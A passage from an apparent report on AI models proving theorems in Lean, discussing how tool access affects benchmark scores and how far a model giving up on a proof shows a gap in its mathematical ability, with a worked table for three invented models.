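Testing conditions also partly explain why scores on other benchmarks are lower than on ProofBench. ProofBench provides library search and error messages, whereas MA-ProofBench, published in June 2026, required a complete proof in one go. GPT-5.5's 16% on MA-ProofBench's undergraduate analysis problems measures how well the model writes Lean without being able to check it. It could do much better with tools, as GPT-5.4 did on CAM-Bench.

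### What a refusal says about different models

As models get better at writing Lean, their remaining failures are more likely to come from not finding a correct mathematical argument. The table shows this for three invented models that each find a correct argument for 80% of problems, assuming that automated tactics never succeed when the model has not found one.

| Arguments written successfully in Lean (w) | Success rate in Lean | Failures caused by a missing argument |
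|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 95% | 76% | 83% |

If the models refuse on a random subset of the problems they fail, the same refusal would therefore be weak evidence of a mathematical gap in the first model and fairly strong evidence in the third. Real models also improve at mathematics. If a model succeeds at each step 98% of the time, only about half of its few failures come from a missing argument.

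o3's place in this table is unknown. Its refusals came from a single-turn test in 2025. Under such conditions DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same period, failed to write any of its correct graduate-level arguments in Lean. o3's refusals are therefore poor evidence that it could not do the mathematics. They are not evidence that it could, either. The *FATE* experts had no prose from o3 to grade, because it went straight to Lean code, and the informal trials by Biyani and colleagues were not systematic.

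For open models in 2026, whether giving up in Lean shows a gap in mathematical ability depends on how the model was trained. If a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.1 refused to prove an analysis theorem in Lean, that would be very weak evidence of a gap, since it can prove most such theorems in prose but almost none in Lean. A specialized prover that gives up is more likely to lack the argument, at least on graduate-level algebra. Of the three specialized provers in *FATE*, two had a correct argument less than 40% of the time and the third less than half the time.

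It would be surprising if one of the models that completed ProofBench gave up on a theorem of similar difficulty with the same tools. Before concluding that the model lacked the mathematics, a tester should check whether the formal statement is false and whether the model had enough time and tokens. On harder theorems, gaps in the model's mathematical knowledge become a more plausible explanation, but so do gaps in Lean's library. A perfect score on 100 problems does not show which gap would stop the model first.

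The test suggested for o3's printed refusal, in which the tester supplies the idea and asks only for the Lean proof, would also work for these models. To allow for luck, the tester should also repeat the request without the idea. Prose hints lowered the Goedel provers' scores, so it would be better to give a specialized prover the key intermediate claims as Lean statements.
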